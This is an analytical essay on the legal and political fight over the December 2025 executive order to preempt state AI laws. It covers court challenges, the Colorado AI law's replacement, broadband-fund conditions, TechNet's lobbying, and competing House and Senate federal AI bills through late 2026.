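Many critics began by objecting that the president lacked the authority to preempt state AI laws. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) argued that the Constitution gives him no power to do so by executive order and that Congress has not delegated any. Shatorah Roberson of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law objected on democratic grounds, saying a president "can't just preempt state laws without going through the democratic process" (quoted in Bedayn, *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*, 2025). In EPIC's *Trump signs executive order on 'national framework' for AI regulation* (2025), John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) pointed out that Trump had not identified any legal authority for the executive branch to preempt state laws.

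Supporters could answer that the order doesn't itself preempt state laws and leaves that to courts, agencies and Congress. Castro made roughly this argument, writing that Trump meant executive action "to catalyze—not replace" Congress. The order's text supports this reply, so much of the objection about authority is aimed at something the order doesn't do. But the administration had invited the objection. Trump promised "One Rulebook" before the signing, and Sacks told reporters that the country needed a single federal standard and "that's what the EO says".

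If the order works only through courts and agencies, its force depends on the legal arguments they can use. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that it would "hit a brick wall in the courts" (MacKenzie, in *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*). Lawyers who advise companies were also doubtful, though more cautious. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) expected little practical effect in the short or medium term and told companies to assume that states would keep enforcing their laws. Three months later, Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State AI Regulation* (2026) still said the administration's likely legal theories could meet "significant obstacles in court".

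### Do state AI laws unlawfully burden interstate commerce?

Two days before the signing, Sacks suggested that the federal government could override state AI laws because it has the power to regulate interstate commerce. But that power belongs to Congress, which had not used it to override those laws. The Justice Department therefore has to rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state laws that courts have inferred from Congress's power.

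The limit is strictest for laws that discriminate against companies from other states. A law requiring every chatbot company to tell users they are talking to a machine does not discriminate, since it treats Texas and California companies alike. To challenge such a law, the department would have to argue that the burden on the rest of the country is too great.

John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought this argument would fail. In Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025), he said that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time" and cited a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld California's rules on pork, although they affected farmers in other states. Northey and Clark also found the current court generally sympathetic to states that set their own rules, even when those rules burden outsiders.

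Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, made the best argument against state regulation of AI models. He told Governing that a state's rules on how companies train, evaluate and deploy models set the bar for the entire country, because companies cannot afford to tailor their products to each state. The Chamber made a similar complaint about the strictest state, but Frazier argued on constitutional grounds that no state may regulate as if it were "stepping into the shoes of Congress".

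The pork decision weakens the claim, since farmers outside California also had to change their methods to sell there. A court might still find that a training rule reaches further than a labeling rule, because it is harder to train a model for just one state than to show a label only to users there. The outcome could therefore differ from one AI law to the next, and the Justice Department would have to prove the burden each time.

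### Do existing federal rules already override state AI laws?

Trump's other suggested ground for lawsuits was that existing federal regulations preempt some state AI laws. Pat Parenteau, an emeritus professor at Vermont Law and Graduate School, told Northey and Clark that no federal law "categorically preempts the states in this arena". A state law might still conflict with a specific federal statute, but courts decide that on the facts of each case.

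Under the order's FTC theory, a state law that requires untruthful AI output makes companies deceive their customers. Trump had suggested that Colorado's discrimination law might require such output, but Brianna Titone, one of its sponsors, disagreed. She said that AI systems already produce many false results, and that those errors are probably why they discriminate. If she is right about a given system, correcting it would make its output more accurate, and there would be no conflict with federal law. The administration would have to show that complying with the Colorado law made a company mislead someone.

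The argument over the FCC is more technical, and the attorneys general set out their side in detail. They were responding to a question the FCC had asked in September, before the order: whether state AI laws were in effect prohibiting companies from providing telecommunications services. Federal law does let the commission override state rules that do this. The attorneys general argued that it could not use that power against AI laws, for these reasons:

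- Telecommunications means carrying a user's information from one point to another without changing it. A chatbot generates and transforms information, which makes it an "information service" under the same law.
- The FCC has no authority to regulate information services. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that where the commission cannot regulate, it cannot preempt state law either.
- Even for telecommunications, a state rule must actually or effectively prohibit the service. A law on deepfakes or rent-setting software does not stop anyone from running a network.

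They also warned that if the FCC had this power, it could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who electronically filed a brief full of citations an AI system had made up.

In this filing, the attorneys general answered two of TechNet's allies by name. INCOMPAS had told the FCC that companies use AI to detect spam and fraud and to route calls, and the Chamber had pointed to AI that manages networks and repairs faults. The attorneys general replied that both groups were confusing using software in a business with providing a telecommunications service.

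The industry groups have a narrow point here. If a state barred a telephone company from using AI to route calls, the law might well hinder its service, and the FCC might be able to act. That reasoning would not apply to a state law on companion chatbots or hiring. It is even harder to apply to the disclosure standard for AI models that Trump asked the FCC to consider, because most developers of those models do not run telephone networks.

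In its parallel notice on wireless networks, the FCC asked commenters to "provide legal theories" for its authority. State of California et al.'s *Reply Comments* (2026), which 19 attorneys general filed in January, treated the request as a sign that the commission had none. FCC commissioner Anna Gomez had already called the agency's authority "dubious at best", according to Regulatory Oversight.

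### Can agencies add AI conditions to grants?

Congress often attaches conditions to money it gives the states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold some highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The court also said such conditions must relate to the purpose of the money and be clear, so that states know what they are accepting.

Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the December order breaks these limits because a president may not "unilaterally and retroactively" change the terms of grants to states. In his view, Congress, not the president, sets the terms, and nobody may change them after a state has accepted. The broadband program seems vulnerable to both objections, since Congress created it in 2021 without any condition about AI laws.

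INCOMPAS defended the condition as an incentive that keeps broadband money from being "wasted as a result of onerous AI laws", and argued that infrastructure and AI policy belong together. That argument helps meet the requirement that a condition relate to the grant's purpose, but it does not show that Congress allowed the Commerce Department to add the condition. Trump's wording limits the penalty to what federal law allows, which suggests that his lawyers saw this legal problem.

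The administration has a somewhat stronger legal case for other federal grants. If an agency announces an AI condition before a state applies, it has not changed the terms afterward, but it still needs a statute that permits the condition. Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* reported that Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy expected states to sue over this use of federal money.

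### Would states lose protections with nothing in their place?

Many critics objected mainly to the order's timing rather than its legality. Writing for the center-left think tank Third Way, Whittaker argued in *Statement on Trump's Executive Order on Blocking State AI Laws* that Congress should set safety standards before dealing with the patchwork of state laws. The Center for Humane Technology's *CHT's Response to President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption* warned that freezing the state lawmaking that now provides "meaningful guardrails" would leave the public vulnerable.

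EPIC also wanted a federal law, but as a minimum that states could add to. Congress can "set a strong floor and allow states to continue to address new risks", its deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, said in EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025). Common Sense Media argued in its *Comment on Executive Order, "Ensuring A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) that states should keep this freedom because seatbelt requirements and smoking bans began as state laws. Both groups would accept a national standard that TechNet could also call strong, as long as states could go further.

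Supporters answered that the order spares the most important protections. "Kid safety, we're going to protect", Sacks said at the signing, and Castro praised the order for "carving out" child safety. But the order's text exempts child safety laws only from the proposed legislation, so the public had only Sacks's word that they would also be spared in lawsuits and grant decisions. It is also hard to decide which laws count as child safety laws. Josh Becker, a California state senator who co-authored the companion chatbot law that TechNet had opposed, asked whether that law was safe from the order, since only parts of it deal with children.

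Some advocates feared that the order would deter states from regulating AI even if it lost in court. Adam Billen of Encode, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks and child safety, predicted a "huge" chilling effect because states would fear attack by the administration. The first reactions did not support this prediction. DeSantis went ahead with his proposals, and the leader of Connecticut's senate said the state would press on with broad regulation. But defiant politicians are more likely to speak publicly than legislators who drop a bill to protect their state's broadband money.

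### Did the order serve large companies?

Consumer groups saw the order as a favor to the industry. Public Citizen's *Trump Grants His Greedy Big Tech Buddies' Christmas Wish With Dangerous AI Preemption EO* called it a "reward to Big Tech", and the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Trump's Executive Order on State AI Regulation* (2025) called it a "last-ditch effort to prop up Big Tech". Liana Keesing of the nonprofit Issue One said technology companies had spent millions on lobbying, and had donated to the new White House ballroom, to obtain what she called a federal moratorium. States can still make and enforce AI laws, so the order is not a moratorium.

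Some on the right shared this suspicion. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies objected that a populist movement should not "cut out the people" when so much was at stake. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that Sacks was "completely" misleading the president about preemption.

There is good evidence that large companies wanted the order. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) reported that the order followed months of lobbying led by OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz. Trump said he had consulted many technology leaders and indicated that Apple's Tim Cook was one of them. These critics directed their criticism at Trump and the industry as a whole, but it also applies indirectly to TechNet because OpenAI and Google are members. The lobbying does not prove that the policy is wrong, or that only large companies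 would gain from it, since fixed legal costs are probably a greater burden for start-ups.

The order may not have given companies of any size what they wanted, at least at first. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, told Governing that existing research suggests regulatory uncertainty harms innovation more than complicated compliance does. After the December 2025 order, start-ups still had to obey the same state laws, and they also had to guess which ones the Justice Department would challenge and whether it would succeed.

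## What has become of the order and of the federal standard TechNet asked for?

A year after Trump signed the December order, Congress had not passed the federal standard that TechNet wanted. The Justice Department had joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, which the state then replaced with a narrower law. The Commerce Department had missed its deadlines for listing onerous state laws and tying broadband money to them. In the House, the leading proposal began in June as a three-year block on state laws about AI development. By late November, its Democratic co-author was rewriting the follow-up bill to let stricter state laws stand. TechNet commented on the early proposals without endorsing any.

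### Colorado's law in court and in the legislature

SB24-205, the Colorado law that Trump criticized in his order, was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. It covered AI that helps make decisions such as who gets a job, a mortgage or a university place, and it required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Proskauer (2026), a law firm that advises employers, called it the most comprehensive AI law in the country and told clients to prepare for risk management programs, impact assessments, annual reviews and disclosures.

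The law also covered unintended discrimination. If a hiring tool rejected far more women than men, its supplier and the employer could be liable even if neither intended it. But the law exempted AI that companies used to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on April 9. It argued that the law violated the Constitution and asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the state from enforcing it during the case. On April 24 the federal government moved to join the suit on xAI's side. Proskauer believed this was the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order.

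The Justice Department (2026) based its case on the Equal Protection Clause. It argued that a company can prevent unequal results only by considering race and sex when it builds its system, so Colorado was in effect forcing companies to discriminate. It also objected that the diversity exemption allowed companies to treat people differently on purpose.

Trump had suggested two other grounds for such suits, interstate commerce and existing federal regulations. The department cited neither, relying instead on the order's catch-all for laws the Attorney General considers unlawful. This limits how much the case could help TechNet, because a court could strike down Colorado's law on equal-protection grounds without deciding whether differing state rules burden national companies. The equal-protection argument would also be little help against laws on chatbot labels or safety reports, which don't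 concern how companies treat people of different races or sexes.

The argument is hard to judge even for Colorado. An employer might fix a biased hiring tool by dropping a question that screens out women and doesn't predict job performance, and would then treat every applicant alike. But to find that question, the employer would have to compare the results for men and women, and the department objected to companies using demographic characteristics in this way.

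The legislature acted before the court had settled any of this. Its replacement bill, SB 26-189, passed the state House 57 to 6 on May 9, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*. The new law had replaced the old one by May 14, as LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reported, and companies have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

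Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, describes the new law as narrower. It applies to AI that uses personal data to make predictions or recommendations that materially influence important decisions about people. Developers must give deployers technical documentation, and deployers must notify the people affected. The state attorney general proposed detailed rules in August and scheduled a hearing on them for October 26. Mills also reported that the lawsuit was continuing and that enforcement was suspended because of it. The suspension does not mean a judge has found the law unconstitutional. Courts seldom rule on repealed statutes, so xAI may have to challenge the new law instead.

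Colorado still regulates AI decisions, and it would probably have rewritten SB24-205 even without the December order. The state had already postponed the law once, TechNet and local business groups had been pressing for changes since 2024, and Proskauer noted in April that efforts to amend it were under way. The lawsuit probably sped up the repeal, since the House voted 15 days after the Justice Department stepped in.

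### Has any state lost money or dropped a bill?

The Commerce Department's list of onerous laws and its notice on broadband money were due on March 11, 2026. Proskauer's *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers*, written that spring, found that the department had published neither. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the BEAD program, had trouble deciding what "onerous" meant. Its chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, said in February that officials were trying to narrow the definition.

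The agency then kept moving the date for its guidance on the leftover money:

- In early March, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, said the agency was "taking additional time" to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*.
- On April 22, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that NTIA would finish "over the next two months", as Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD 'Non Deployment Funds'* (2026) recounts.
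- In June, Roth promised a House subcommittee guidance "this summer".
- On September 3, NTIA announced a further round of network building and left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance", according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026).

An NTIA spokesperson said the remaining guidance would follow once the agency had a better sense of what the new round would cost. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) gives maximum lengths for each stage that add up to 277 days, so the wait could last into June 2027.

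The new round also reduces the penalty. About $21 billion remains in the program, and Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that reaching the extra homes and businesses could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. Trump's AI condition applies only to money not meant for building networks, so it would presumably cover the rest, roughly $12 billion to $15 billion.

Through September, no state could have lost this money because of an AI law, because NTIA had not told states how they could spend it. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that states were still waiting for an answer on September 30, when senators pressed the agency again. California, which has more AI laws than most states, accepted its BEAD funding in November. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the state disputed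 conditions affecting its rules on net neutrality and on telephone companies' duty to serve everyone in their area. The article does not name AI among the disputed subjects.

The threat of losing money seems to have had more effect than the missing rule. In May, Louisiana legislators halted several AI bills after the White House threatened the state's broadband funds, according to *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). In Utah, Doug Fiefia, the Republican representative who had objected to the order in December, withdrew a bill that the White House had called unfixable. The bill would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He plans to bring it back next session.

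These cases give some support to Adam Billen's prediction that the order would deter states even if it failed in court. Without a list, legislators also can't tell which bills are safe. Democratic states were harder to deter. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed SB 5, a broad AI bill, even though CCIA had asked for a veto. Mills reports that since October 1, Connecticut employers giving formal notice of layoffs have had to disclose whether AI was involved. California has passed a law to certify independent organizations that check AI companies' safety claims. So the pressure may have worked best on states run by Trump's party, though two states are limited evidence.

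### The two commissions

The FTC was also due to act by March 11. It eventually voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, and accepted them until July 31. The FTC argued that Colorado's original law "appears to coerce" companies into changing what their models produce, and that federal law impliedly preempts such a law where the two conflict. Colorado had replaced the law by the time comments closed.

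PPC Land explains that the FTC's theory concerns a company that adjusts accurate results to avoid liability but still markets its system as putting accuracy first. On this account, the company deceives customers by not disclosing the adjustment, so a company that disclosed it would seem to satisfy both Colorado and the FTC.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that did not defend the state laws as policy, raised a similar objection. It told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with both that law and the FTC Act. EPIC (2026) went further and argued that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws.

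The FCC's deadline for opening its proceeding on a disclosure standard is counted from the day the Commerce Department publishes its list, so the delay in publishing it left TechNet more dependent on Congress for any federal rule.

### What TechNet asked for in March

The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on March 20, as the order had required. The framework sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast. Under the order, the framework had to leave some subjects, such as child safety, to the states.

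TechNet's response, which came just after its annual lobby day, was more specific than its December statement. Moore wanted a "risk-based approach focused on high-risk uses and national security concerns". She also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, to develop "science-based standards for trustworthy AI". TechNet asked for a national policy that would avoid a patchwork of conflicting state laws "while protecting consumers and our workforce".

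This fills in some of what was missing in December. NIST would write the standards, and rules would focus on the most dangerous uses. But Moore did not say whether companies would have to follow NIST's standards, what would happen to those that didn't, or whether a state could require more.

Her wording also makes the split between federal and state roles less clear. TechNet's fact sheet had left harmful uses of AI to the states, but in March she wanted the federal framework to focus on high-risk uses. The usual examples are hiring, lending and medical decisions, which Colorado regulates. A federal law on those uses could displace much more state law than one on model development.

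CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, praised the framework's urgency but warned that, in federal rules, "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge".

### From a three-year freeze to a narrower bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. The bill would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and the leading AI companies to undergo audits twice a year. In exchange, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

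The proposal would have imposed temporary ceiling preemption, which bars states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones. Unlike the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, it would have put federal duties on developers. It was also narrower, because it dealt with the development of models rather than their use. California's SB 53, which covers the most powerful models, would very likely have been suspended. A law forbidding insurers to let AI deny claims on its own would probably have survived, because it governs how a business uses AI. It would have been harder to tell whether the proposal covered laws like Colorado's, which put duties on both developers and users.

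Labor unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an AI safety group complained the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Fiefia was still criticizing a three-year freeze in December, saying at a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

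The draft bill had a Democratic co-author and offered TechNet much of what it had requested. Yet Moore said only that it "should help advance the long-overdue conversation in Congress" about clear national rules that avoid a patchwork of state laws. TechNet looked forward to joining the discussions. Trade groups often withhold endorsement at this stage because their members are still reading the text, and some of TechNet's members would have faced the audits.

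On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to catch the most powerful systems. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" suggests that laws already in force, such as SB 53, might survive. Laws on chatbots for children, deepfakes or hiring would mostly fall outside those areas.

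Moore's July statement did not mention state laws or praise the bill's preemption clause. She said the country needed "a federal framework for evaluating national security risks" and welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation". She was warmer about the June draft than she had been in June, calling it "a constructive starting point" that reflected a careful balance. That might mean TechNet preferred the broader draft, with its broader preemption, or it might equally be courtesy to two lawmakers whose help TechNet needs.

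The Senate was meanwhile working on a much stronger bill. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm. The draft would also let the government stop the release of unsafe models and would override state AI laws. It would thus be both strict toward companies and able to displace state law, the two senses of "strong" that Moore's December statement had left open.

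### What would a federal floor change?

On November 19, about two weeks after the congressional elections, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reported that the revision changes the clause on state laws to floor preemption, which would leave more protective state laws in force. She had not yet released the full text.

The June draft would have stopped Utah for three years from enforcing the rules on safety protocols and incident reports in Fiefia's bill. The July bill would probably have blocked those rules too, because they would count as new transparency and reporting obligations, although Fiefia's protection for employees who speak out might have been allowed. Under Trahan's outline, Utah could pass all of Fiefia's bill, provided its rules were more protective than the federal ones.

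A floor leaves companies with the problem the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had described, that the strictest large state sets the rules for everyone. How much this matters depends on how strict the floor is. If Congress required audits, incident reports and published safety plans, few states might go further, and most companies could work from one set of rules. Alan Butler of EPIC argued for roughly this at the December panel. He wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any remaining direct conflicts.

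Schruers, on the same panel, said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". That sounds open to a strong federal floor, but he also wanted a standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. His example of conflicting laws was better than any the industry gave in 2025: some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they could use to do it. A company might still comply with both by checking ages and then deleting the data, where the law allows that. He also wanted lawmakers to define what auditors would measure before requiring audits.

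The elections improved the prospects for a floor, because House Democrats, who had rejected the three-year freeze, will have a majority when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the old Congress ends, so Trahan and Obernolte will have to introduce it again. Trump would still have to sign whatever passes, unless two thirds of each house overrode his veto. A law that protects stricter state rules is close to the opposite of what he ordered in December 2025.

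TechNet issued its July statement before Trahan's change, so the statement doesn't show whether the association would accept a floor. Its earlier requests give mixed evidence. In March, Moore asked for a national policy that "avoids a patchwork of conflicting state laws", which is hard to reconcile with a law that lets states add to it. But in December she promised that states would "still play a vital role", and that promise would be easier to keep under Trahan's outline than under any of the other bills.
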